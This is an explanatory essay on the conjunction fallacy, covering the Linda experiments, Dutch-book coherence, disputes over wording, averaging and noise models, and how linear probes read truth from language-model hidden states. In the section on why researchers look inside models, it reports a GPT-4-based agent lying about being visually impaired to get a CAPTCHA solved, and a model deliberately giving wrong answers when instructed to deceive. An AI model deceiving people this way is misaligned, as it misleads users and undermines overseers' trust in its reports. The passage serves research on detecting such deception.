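# The conjunction fallacy and the reading of beliefs from language models

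## What are the conjunction rule and a belief probe?

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. The best-known example comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked people about a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement. The rest were about other jobs or pastimes, such as teaching in an elementary school, selling insurance, or working in a bookstore and taking yoga classes. A shorter version kept only the two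 bank-teller statements and asked which was more probable.

Most people pick the feminist bank teller. That answer cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Researchers can give a language model the same pair of statements and test it without relying on its answers. They can use a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers inside the model as input and predicts whether a statement is true. Many researchers treat the probe's score as a sign of what the model believes. If a probe scored "bank teller and feminist" above "bank teller", the model might have beliefs that break the laws of probability, much as people seem to. Or the probe might be measuring something other than belief, such as how well a statement fits the description, in which case the score would be poor evidence about the model's beliefs.

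### The conjunction rule

Suppose that 100 women fit Linda's description, that 5 of them are bank tellers, and that 4 of those 5 are feminists. Every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so feminist bank tellers can never outnumber bank tellers, whatever numbers we choose.

The same proof works in symbols. Write A for "Linda is a bank teller" and B for "Linda is active in the feminist movement". Every case of A is either a case with B or a case without it, so

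P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

The conjunction rule is that P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B). The first part holds because P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), and the last term is never negative. Swapping A and B proves the second part.

The conjunction rule holds whether or not A and B are independent, where independent means that learning one would not change the probability of the other. People sometimes remember a different formula, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), which does require independence. The rule also holds given Linda's description, as long as both probabilities are conditional on that description. Tversky and Kahneman add that it holds in several alternatives to standard probability theory, including possibility theory and the theory of belief functions.

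People can also disagree about Linda without breaking the rule. One person may put the chance that she is a bank teller at 0.01 and another at 0.6, and neither has broken any law of probability, because the rule only constrains how one person's probabilities relate to each other. This makes it a convenient test for a measuring instrument, because an experimenter can check two scores against each other without knowing the true answer to either question. The size of a violation is the excess, P(A and B) minus the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and any excess above zero breaks the rule.

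### Credence, coherence and a sure loss

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A set of credences is coherent when it satisfies the three axioms of probability: no probability is negative, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that one or other of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of their probabilities. The conjunction rule follows from these axioms. Pettigrew (2020), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, gives a similar everyday example: nobody should be more confident that a person is taller than six feet than that the person is taller than five feet.

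The traditional argument for coherence uses bets. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.10 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.25 that she is a feminist bank teller. If Ann's credences set the prices she finds fair, a ticket that pays 100 dollars if Linda is a teller is worth 10 dollars to her, and a ticket that pays 100 dollars if Linda is a feminist teller is worth 25. A bookmaker sells Ann the second ticket for 25 dollars and buys the first from her for 10. Ann considers both trades fair, but she is certain to lose at least 15 dollars, because whenever the ticket she bought pays 100 dollars, she owes 100 dollars on the ticket she sold.

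| What Linda turns out to be | Ann collects | Ann pays out | Ann's overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feminist bank teller | 100 | 100 | −15 |
| A bank teller but not a feminist | 0 | 100 | −115 |
| Not a bank teller | 0 | 0 | −15 |

Whatever happens, Ann loses at least the excess multiplied by the 100-dollar stake. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, and the words "coherent" and "incoherent" in this sense come from Bruno de Finetti. A theorem guarantees that someone can construct a Dutch book against any betting prices that violate the axioms. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that, given some restrictions on the bets, no one can construct a Dutch book against prices that obey the axioms.

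The argument is limited because Ann can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of both trades would give her a sure gain. So the fault in her credences can hardly be that they will cost her money. Ramsey and de Finetti both thought of incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and on that view the bets expose it. Philosophers still argue about whether the view can be defended.

Coherence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.8 that she is a feminist bank teller satisfies the conjunction rule but is probably badly mistaken about Linda. Coherence is different from calibration, which compares credences with how often the statements are true. Of the statements to which a calibrated forecaster gives a probability of 80 percent, 80 percent are true.

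### From a sentence to hidden states

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model first splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Tokens that tend to occur in similar contexts have similar vectors.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a mechanism called attention in each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for a given token at a given layer is a hidden state, and researchers also call its numbers activations. A 32-layer model therefore produces 640 hidden states for a 20-token sentence, each with thousands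 of entries in the models researchers usually probe. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

In models of this type, information flows only forward through the text. The two Linda statements begin with the same five words, so if the same description comes before them, the hidden state at "teller" is the same in both. The words about feminism come later and cannot affect it. Measuring anything about the whole conjunction therefore requires a hidden state from the end of the sentence, which is why most probes use the final token. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the closing full stop because the state at the last word sometimes mainly reflected which word it was.

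### What a linear probe computes

The simplest and most common probe is linear. It turns one hidden state into one number between 0 and 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, and the vector w holds the probe's weights, one for each entry of h. To compute w·h, the probe multiplies each entry by its weight and adds the results. The constant b, called the bias, shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any total z to a number between 0 and 1, and a total of zero becomes 0.5. For a toy hidden state of three entries, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.1, the total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.0, and p is about 0.73.

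The vector w defines a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score depends on how far h lies along it. Researchers call such a direction a "truth direction" if it separates true statements from false ones.

The weights come from labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark built their examples from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", filled in to make both true and false statements. A researcher runs every statement through the model and stores the hidden state from a chosen layer. The researcher then adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible, leaving the language model unchanged. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, which for a score of p is −ln(p) if the statement is true and −ln(1 − p) if it is false. A score of 0.73 therefore gives a penalty of 0.31 on a true statement and 1.31 on a false one.

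*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) follows a typical recipe. It subtracts the average hidden state from each example, omits the bias, trains the probe for 1,000 steps, and holds out 30 percent of the statements for testing. Marks and Tegmark also used a probe that needs no step-by-step training, in which w is the average hidden state of the true statements minus the average for the false ones. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose the layer where true and false statements lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

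The probe's formula contains no probability theory beyond keeping p between 0 and 1. "Linda is a bank teller" and the longer statement have different hidden states and so get separate scores, and nothing in the arithmetic forces the second score to be lower. Any coherence has to come from how the model arranges its hidden states or from the training examples.

Second, the sigmoid always rises with its input, so a given probe ranks two statements in the same order as w·h does. Changing b, or multiplying all the weights by the same positive number, can change the size of an excess but cannot remove a violation. Third, the labels are all 0 or 1, so the training data contain no examples of intermediate probabilities. The probe's intermediate scores reflect how far a hidden state lies from the boundary between the two groups, and reading them as degrees of belief about an unsettled matter such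 as Linda's job requires further argument.

### Why researchers look inside, and the four readouts

An experimenter who wants to learn a person's honest credences can offer bets or pay for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that neither works well on a language model, which cannot receive the money and may have no interest in it. But researchers can inspect and alter every number in the network, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein compare using a probe to trying to tell from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are considering.

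The practical reason to build belief probes is that a model's words can differ from what it represents. Marks and Tegmark cite a case that OpenAI documented in 2023, in which an agent based on GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) by claiming to have impaired vision. The agent's private working text included a line about not revealing that it was a robot. Researchers can also produce this difference on purpose. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to label simple factual statements as true or false. It got 97 percent right under a neutral instruction and 10 percent when told to be deceptive. A model that scores so far below chance must be using information about the right answers, and a good probe might recover them. Researchers hope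 probes will also work on questions whose answers no human can check, where a trustworthy readout would be most useful.

A readout, here, is any number that someone takes as the model's credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish three main techniques that work from a model's outputs, and set aside a fourth group that works from its internal states. Probes belong to that last group, which gives four readouts:

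- A stated probability. The experimenter asks how confident the model is that Linda is a bank teller, and the model writes "10%".
- A token probability. The experimenter asks whether the statement is true or false and records the probabilities of the possible answers before the model produces one. Some probability usually goes to irrelevant tokens, so *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) divides the probability of the "correct" option by the sum for "correct" and "incorrect". Values of 0.60 and 0.20 give a readout of 0.75.
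- A share of sampled answers. The experimenter asks the same question many times and counts. If 95 answers out of 100 agree, the readout is 0.95. Because the method depends on answers that the model generates, it cannot score a ready-made statement directly, as *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) points out. Someone first has to turn the statement into a question.
- A probe score, the p of the formula above.

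The token probability differs from the probability of the sentence as text, which any language model can also supply. Text probability measures what is likely to come next in writing, which can conflict with the truth. For example, Marks and Tegmark observe that Llama-2-70B ranks "France" as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", although it makes the sentence false. Text probability would also pass one version of the Linda test trivially, because a string of words can never be less probable than a longer string that begins with it. The token-probability readout avoids this by putting the statement inside a question and measuring only the probability of the answer.

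## What did experiments find when people judged conjunctions?

The Linda problem was one of dozens that Tversky and Kahneman gave to more than 3,000 people. They wrote the problems so that a specific event would fit a description better, or come to mind more easily, than the broader event that includes it. Because the problems were designed to produce the error, the results are not an unbiased estimate of how common it is, as Tversky and Kahneman point out.

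### The Linda experiments

To check that Linda's description worked as intended, Tversky and Kahneman asked 88 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia to rank the eight statements by how closely she resembled a typical member of each group. Of these students, 85 percent ranked "feminist bank teller" below "feminist" and above "bank teller." This order is reasonable for resemblance, since an extra detail can make a category resemble Linda more, but it is an error when people use it to rank probability.

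In the direct test, each person ranked all eight statements by probability. Of 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89 percent ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". So did 90 percent of 53 graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course, and 85 percent of 32 doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced ones.

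In the indirect test, one group ranked the conjunction with five other statements, and another ranked the same five with "bank teller" and "feminist" listed separately, so nobody could compare the conjunction with its parts. Among the undergraduates, the conjunction had an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. The averages were the same in the direct test, where people saw both statements. Tversky and Kahneman had expected even untrained people to notice the overlap in that test and apply the rule.

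People reading a list of eight statements might not notice that two of them overlap. Tversky and Kahneman therefore showed a new group only the two bank-teller statements, and 85 percent still judged the conjunction more probable. They then tried several other versions.

| Task | Participants | Share favouring the conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
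| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Choose the more convincing of two arguments | 58 undergraduates | 65% |
| Rate the conjunction and "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose one statement for a hypothetical 10-dollar bet | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

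In the version with arguments, students read a correct explanation of why Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, and a rival argument that she resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. Most found the resemblance argument more convincing. In later interviews, participants often accepted the conjunction rule without seeing why it should settle the question. One said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

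Statistical training made no difference when people ranked eight statements, but it helped a great deal when they rated two. Training seems to help people apply the conjunction rule once they can easily see that the rule is relevant. The description of Linda mattered too. When Tversky and Kahneman described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the conjunction below both of its parts.

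### Doctors, forecasters and tennis

Experts made the error too, even in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman gave medical problems to 103 internists. One problem described a 55-year-old woman with blood clots in her lungs after gallbladder surgery. Shortness of breath is typical of this condition and partial paralysis is very unusual, yet most doctors thought she was more likely to have both symptoms than to have partial paralysis. In direct tests on five such problems, between 73 and 100 percent of the doctors broke the conjunction rule, with an average of 91 percent. When another 24 doctors discussed their own errors as a group, they did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

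In October 1980, 93 people ranked possible results for Björn Borg if he reached the next Wimbledon final. Borg had just won his fifth title and seemed very hard to beat. Seventy-two percent of the people thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set.

In the forecasting experiments, each person judged only one version of the question. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very large values) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events.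 Among 245 undergraduates, the average estimate was 2.2 percent for a deadly flood anywhere in North America and 3.1 percent for a California earthquake that caused a deadly flood. The contradictions are between group averages, since no individual judged both versions.

An obvious link between two events also makes the error more common. Of 115 students, 58 percent thought that a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the statement about age concerned an unrelated man, 29 percent of 90 students made the error. Some people even rate a conjunction as more likely than either of its parts. Of 96 Stanford students, 48 percent did so when judging whether a runner would complete the second half of a mile in under 1:55 and the whole mile in under four minutes.

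### Did participants understand the words differently?

Tversky and Kahneman call an answer a fallacy only if most people who give it would agree, after an explanation, that they had made a real error and should have known better. People who had misunderstood the question would more likely insist that they had known the conjunction rule all along. Critics argue that many participants understood the question differently, because "bank teller", "and" and "probability" each have more than one natural reading.

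People can take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist when it appears next to a statement about a feminist bank teller. On that reading, ranking the conjunction higher is coherent. If four out of five bank tellers who fit Linda's description are feminists, feminist tellers outnumber the others by four to one. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) reviewed several attempts to prevent this reading in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*. Macdonald and Gilhooly wrote that the bank teller "may or may not be active" in the movement and asked what would probably be true of Linda in ten years. Violations of the conjunction rule fell from 75 to 21 percent. Agnoli and Krantz tried a similar phrase and found no support for the explanation. Dulany and Hilton asked 61 participants afterwards how they had understood "bank teller". Of the 32 who had ranked the conjunction higher, 16 had understood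 it as the experimenters intended.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer conclude that between 20 and 50 percent of participants read "bank teller" as excluding feminists. That reading could explain many of the Linda answers, but not the doctors' answers. Of the 62 doctors Tversky and Kahneman asked, 60 said they had assumed the patient might have other symptoms besides the one they were judging.

Another way to prevent this reading is to list the excluded case as a separate option, as Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004) did in *The conjunction fallacy*. The technique suits a problem reproduced in *The role of linguistic interpretation in human failures of reasoning* (Mascarenhas, 2016), in which participants judge whether a randomly chosen Scandinavian is more likely to have blond hair or to have blond hair and blue eyes. With a third option, blond hair without blue eyes, participants have little reason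 to think that "blond hair" excludes blue eyes. Many people still chose the conjunction.

The word "and" can also join two groups instead of picking out their overlap. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites people who are only one or the other. Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people read the conjunction this way by showing 56 students possible sequences of sets in Borg's match and asking which fitted each statement. Almost all of them counted a sequence as fitting the conjunction only when Borg lost the first set and won the match. But these students had not made the original probability judgments, and the tennis statement used "but", which is harder to misread than the "and" in "bank tellers and active feminists". Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) renewed the argument about "and" in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, and Tentori and Crupi (2012)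 replied in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*.

### What people mean by "probability"

Hertwig and Gigerenzer mainly argue that "probability" has nonmathematical meanings in everyday language, where a probable story can be a plausible or believable one. They also note that people expect a speaker to provide only relevant information. The description of Linda is irrelevant to a mathematical comparison of the two bank-teller statements, so participants may look for a meaning of "probability" that makes the description useful.

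In their first experiment, 18 students in Munich ranked the statements and then explained "probability" to an imaginary participant who did not know the word. Fifteen of the 18 broke the conjunction rule. Only 7 of the students' 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who broke the rule gave no mathematical explanation.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. The students' most common explanation was "possibility", which Hertwig and Gigerenzer count as nonmathematical. But it is possible for Linda to be a feminist bank teller only if it is possible for her to be a bank teller, so that explanation does not make the ranking correct. "Plausibility" is a better defense of the ranking, because a detailed story can be more plausible than a bare statement.

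Hertwig and Gigerenzer's second experiment tested the argument about relevance more directly. Some students in Salzburg first judged how typical Linda was of each category, which gave them a use for the description, and then ranked the statements by probability. Of these students, 59 percent (13 of 22) broke the conjunction rule, compared with 88 percent (21 of 24) of those who only judged probability. Among students who also thought aloud, the shares were 27 percent and 82 percent. The researchers could not explain why the effect was larger when students thought aloud.

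The students' comments show that people can obey the rule for different reasons. In the group that judged typicality and thought aloud, 16 students ranked the conjunction last. Five of them mentioned that feminist bank tellers are included among bank tellers. Seven didn't mention the rule but still gave a coherent ranking, because they thought nobody could be both a feminist and a bank teller.

Experimenters can avoid the word "probability" by asking people to bet. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and asked students to choose a sequence that would win 25 dollars if it appeared somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was RGRRR. Another was GRGRRR, the same sequence with a green added at the start, so it can't appear unless RGRRR does too. The longer sequence has a proportion of greens closer to the die's, and it was chosen by 65 percent of the 125 students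 who played for real money and 62 percent of those who made a hypothetical choice.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer repeat Macdonald's objection that participants may have thought only the number of each colour mattered. If so, the longer option is more likely, because the chance of two greens and four reds in six rolls is 0.082, and the chance of one green and four reds in five rolls is 0.041.

Later experiments tried to rule out several misreadings at once. *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (Sides, Osherson and colleagues, 2002) combined bets with statements that could only be read as conjunctions, and found the fallacy as often with bets as with ordinary probability questions. *A Different Conjunction Fallacy* (Bonini, Tentori and Osherson, 2004) also found frequent violations with bets, after taking care over how people would read both "and" and the single statement. Misunderstanding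 can explain part of the high rate in the original Linda problem, but given these results, it probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

### Asking for numbers of people

People make fewer conjunction errors when they estimate counts instead of percentages. In a health-survey problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave the conjunction the higher estimate. When another 117 students estimated how many of 100 men fell into each category, only 25 percent made that error. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that thinking about individual men makes it easier to see that one group contains the other.

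Hertwig and Gigerenzer found an even larger effect with Linda. They described 200 women who shared her characteristics and asked how many were bank tellers, feminists, and both. None of 20 students broke the rule in one experiment, and 3 of 23 did in another. They attribute the low rates to the word "frequency", which people almost always understand mathematically. As evidence, they report that violations rose to 67 percent (16 of 24) when they kept the 200 women but said that Linda was one of them, chosen by chance, and asked for probabilities. Leaving out the number 200 while still asking for frequencies made little difference, with 4 of 25 students breaking the rule.

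Their explanation fits the Linda results better than the health survey. Hertwig and Gigerenzer classify "What percentage of the men" as a mathematical question, yet most students made errors on it. Asking for numbers of men instead of percentages reduced those errors without removing an ambiguous word, so the meaning of "probability" cannot be the only reason counting helps.

People also break the rule less often when they estimate probabilities than when they rank them. Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite three studies, with 460 participants in total, in which the difference was about 30 percentage points. They also cite a study by Erdfelder, Bröder and Brandt that found a similar gap for frequencies. About half of the difference between the usual probability and frequency versions may therefore come from asking for numbers instead of ranks.

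### An experiment by both sides

Kahneman and Hertwig later tested their disagreement together, with Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) asked people how many of 100 women like Linda belonged to various categories. Each person judged either bank tellers or the conjunction, not both.

Hertwig suspected that the phrase "bank tellers and feminists" led some people to count everyone in either group. In his earlier experiment in Munich, 30 percent of those who judged a similar phrase asked which meaning the experimenter intended. Hertwig expected the conjunction effect to disappear with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", and Kahneman expected it to remain. The three experiments differed in how many other categories, called fillers, participants judged.

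| Category | One filler | No filler | Five fillers, with ranking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Conjunction with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Conjunction with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

The numbers are average estimates out of 100. Every conjunction estimate in the table is significantly higher than the bank-teller estimate above it, except the 21.8 for "and are" without a filler. Kahneman's prediction was right when participants also judged other categories, and Hertwig's was right when they did not, but nobody had predicted that these fillers would matter so much.

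The two sides still disagreed about the reason. Kahneman thought that fillers encourage people to compare Linda with a typical member of each group, whereas a category on its own encourages more careful analysis. Hertwig pointed out that adding five fillers barely changed the estimate for "and are", from 21.8 to 22.8, but reduced the estimate for bank tellers from 21.4 to 14.3. The effect reappeared because of this drop. An experimenter can create or remove a conjunction effect by changing the other items on the page.

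*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), a preregistered replication with 1,032 participants, found the effect again for Linda and found no support for the idea that the ambiguity of "and" caused it. It did not find the effect for James, a rebellious craftsman from an artistic family whom participants judged as an artist, a Republican or both. The original collaboration had mixed results for James, so the effect seems to depend on the person described as well as the wording.

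### Payment, discussion and seeing both statements

The Linda results come mostly from people who answered alone and had nothing to gain from being right. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, offered some participants a small payment. The share who broke the rule was 58 percent without payment and 33 percent with it. Letting people consult one another reduced the share much further, especially in groups of three. Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy may matter little for real economic decisions.

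Payment may change how people read the Linda question, as well as make them try harder. Linda is fictional, so nobody can find out whether she became a bank teller, and an experimenter can only reward the answer that obeys the conjunction rule. Participants learn from the offer that the question has a correct answer, which may discourage them from treating it as a request for an opinion. Real money did not help in the die problem, where the payment depended on the rolls. A third of the people whom Charness and colleagues paid still broke the rule.

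Seeing both options can also reduce the error more than it did in the original ranking test. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked how many words in a 2,000-word passage would have seven letters and end in "ing", and how many would have seven letters and "n" in sixth place. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" also has "n" in sixth place. Separate groups gave average estimates of 425 for "ing" and 212 for "n". When the same people judged both, the averages were 282 and 457, which obey the rule, though 8 of the 31 people still gave "ing" the higher number.

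Averages from separate groups and answers from one person are different kinds of evidence about whether a set of beliefs follows the conjunction rule. Averages can follow the rule even when some individuals break it, and they can break the rule even when the people surveyed would correct themselves if they saw both questions. Tversky and Kahneman found their lowest error rate in a health survey that asked for numbers of men and had people estimate how many were over 55 before they judged the conjunction. Of the 360 students surveyed, 11 percent still gave the conjunction a higher number than one of its parts.

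## Why do people rate a conjunction above one of its parts?

Wording the question carefully, asking people to bet, and asking for counts all reduce violations of the conjunction rule, but some remain. Psychologists have proposed many explanations, and the six below differ on what people do when they judge a probability. On some accounts, people work out a different quantity, such as how well Linda fits a stereotype. On others, they estimate the right quantity from a small or unreliable set of remembered cases. If the errors come only from how people remember cases, a person could have coherent underlying beliefs and still give incoherent answers.

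### Representativeness

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the Linda answers to representativeness, which is how well an outcome fits a description or stereotype. People judge how probable it is that Linda is a feminist bank teller by how much she resembles one. Resemblance doesn't have to follow the conjunction rule, so answers based on it can violate the rule. Kahneman and Shane Frederick later described this as a case of attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one, usually without noticing.

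The account has no formula, but it predicts that people will rank statements by probability in the same order in which other people rank them by resemblance. The two rankings did match in the Linda experiment. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) reviews several decades of such experiments and reports that conjunction errors generally increase with ratings of how typical the person is of each group. It also cites a related error, in which people who saw a photograph of an Alpine scene thought it more likely to come from Switzerland than from Europe.

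The main objection is that the fallacy also appears when people have little to judge resemblance by. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) cites experiments in which Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen asked about imaginary aliens and still found frequent violations. They also found frequent violations when the two parts concerned different people, for example that Bob is a bank teller and Linda is a feminist, a conjunction no single person can resemble. The evidence on separate people is mixed, though. In Tversky and Kahneman's heart-attack problem, the error rate halved when the statement about age concerned an unrelated man.

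Tentori and Crupi (2009), in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, add that critics find representativeness vague and that it fits poorly with forecasts. A Russian invasion followed by a break in diplomatic relations doesn't resemble a stereotype in the way Linda does. Tversky and Kahneman used the term broadly enough to include how well an outcome fits a model of its causes, which covers the forecasts but makes the account harder to refute.

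To test whether people judge probability by resemblance, an experimenter needs resemblance ratings from people who never judge the probabilities. If the explanation is right, people should violate the conjunction rule more often when the conjunction is rated as resembling the description more than its part does. Violations should also disappear when the description gives no stereotype to match, as they nearly did when Tversky and Kahneman described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman.

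### Averaging the parts

People might instead judge each part separately and then mix the two numbers. Early versions of this idea used a plain average. Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues proposed a weighted one, in which the less likely part counts for more:

estimate of (A and B) = w × (estimate of the less likely part) + (1 − w) × (estimate of the more likely part), with w above 0.5

The correct calculation multiplies the probability of one part by the probability of the other given the first, which can't raise the number. But averaging a low probability with a high one gives a result above the low one. The review by Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos gives average estimates from Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen that show where this matters.

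| Kind of pair | Less likely part | More likely part | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unlikely | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| One unlikely, one likely | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Both likely | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The mixed pairs fit a weighted average with w at about 0.72. The best evidence for averaging, however, comes from adding an event of middling probability to different statements. Participants read about Bill, who is intelligent but boring. Adding that he is a park ranger raised their rating of an unlikely statement, that he plays in a rock band, and lowered their rating of a likely one, that he builds radio gliders. This is what would happen if they averaged the probabilities of the two parts.

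But people break the rule less often than averaging predicts. An average always lies between the numbers that go into it, so people who averaged would break the rule for almost every pair of unequal parts. In the table, however, the conjunction falls slightly below both parts when the two are similar. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) also note in *The Bayesian Sampler* that for some conjunctions people break the rule reliably less often than chance, which weighted averaging does not allow.

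Nilsson and colleagues dealt with this by adding random error to the conjunction estimate, which sometimes pushes it below the estimate for the less likely part. On their account, noise hides violations instead of causing them. They tested this by asking each person the same questions twice, and found more violations in the averages of the two answers than in the single answers. This is the expected result if people combine the parts' probabilities with a faulty formula, because averaging repeated answers reduces random error but not the error from the formula.

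Costello and Watts offer another reason for the result. Answers in that experiment came in steps of 10 percentage points, so a conjunction often tied with its part, and averages of two answers tie less often. When they simulated the experiment with noise as the only source of error, violations still rose, from 16 percent of single answers to 19 percent of averages. Two repetitions are therefore too few to distinguish a faulty formula from noise, but with many repetitions the two accounts predict opposite results for most pairs.

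### Probability theory plus noise

Costello and Watts propose that people use a correct method to estimate probabilities from memory, but sometimes misread what they remember. In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event A by counting the remembered cases in which A happened and dividing by the total number remembered. Each time the person reads a case, there is a chance d of counting A as having happened when it didn't, or the reverse.

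If the true share of cases is P, the person correctly counts a share (1 − d)P on average and wrongly adds a share d(1 − P) of the cases that should not count. The expected estimate is the sum:

(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d

These errors make estimates of rare events too high on average, because a rare event has far more non-cases than cases for the person to misread. Estimates of common events are too low for the opposite reason, and only estimates of a probability of 0.5 are right on average. This matches people's well-known tendency to avoid extreme probabilities.

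Now take d = 0.2, P(A) = 0.10 and P(A and B) = 0.08. The expected estimates are 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.2 = 0.26 for A and 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.2 = 0.248 for the conjunction. They are still in the right order, but the gap has shrunk from 0.02 to 0.012. Individual estimates vary around those values with a variance of d(1 − d)/m. With 20 remembered cases, that is 0.16/20 = 0.008, a standard deviation of about 0.09. (Eight percent of 20 is 1.6 cases, which nobody can remember, but the formulas only need the proportion.)

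If the person reads memory again for each question, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.126, roughly ten times the expected gap. A normal approximation that ignores ties gives the conjunction the higher estimate about 46 percent of the time. But estimates out of 20 come in steps of 0.05, so the two sometimes tie, and the conjunction is strictly higher in about 38 percent of cases.

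So a person whose memories are entirely coherent can break the conjunction rule almost half the time. The model predicts the most violations when A is unlikely, B is likely, and nearly every case of A is also a case of B, because the probabilities of A and of "A and B" are then closest together. It cannot predict a violation rate above 50 percent, because even when the two statements have the same expected estimate, either is equally likely to come out higher.

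#### The additive identity

The noise should cancel in some combinations of estimates. Probability theory requires that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. Put the expected estimate in place of each probability, and the sum becomes

(1 − 2d)[P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)] + d + d − d − d = 0

The bracket is zero by the laws of probability, and the four leftover ds cancel. If P(B) is 0.80 in the example above, P(A or B) is 0.82, and combining the expected estimates gives 0.26 + 0.68 − 0.248 − 0.692 = 0. The identity holds on average even though all four expected estimates differ from the true probabilities.

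Costello and Watts tested this by asking 83 people to estimate how often the weather in Ireland is cloudy, frosty, cloudy and frosty, or cloudy or frosty, with the same questions for each of 12 pairs of conditions. Participants broke the conjunction rule in 49 percent of their answers, but the sum averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale.

In other sums, the noise doesn't fully cancel. For example, P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) is zero in probability theory, but it adds two noisy estimates and subtracts only one, so its expected value is d. In a second experiment with 66 people, four sums with an expected value of d averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points, and two with an expected value of 2d averaged 48.7 and 52.7. A single error rate d of about 0.25 fits all six averages.

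This is impressive for a model with so few assumptions, but the additive identity is weaker evidence than Costello and Watts suggest. A plain average also satisfies it, although they argue that no heuristic could make the errors cancel without in effect applying probability theory. If people average A and B to judge both "A and B" and "A or B", the two judgments add up to exactly A + B, as the identity requires. Weighted averages satisfy it too, provided the less likely part has the same weight in the conjunction as the more likely part has in the disjunction.

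The sums in which noise does not cancel out are better at distinguishing between the explanations. Averaging predicts that P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) equals half of P(B) + P(not B), or 50 points if those two estimates add up to 100. Costello and Watts found 26.5 points. A weighted average could predict a value closer to this, but the predicted sum would then change with the probability of A.
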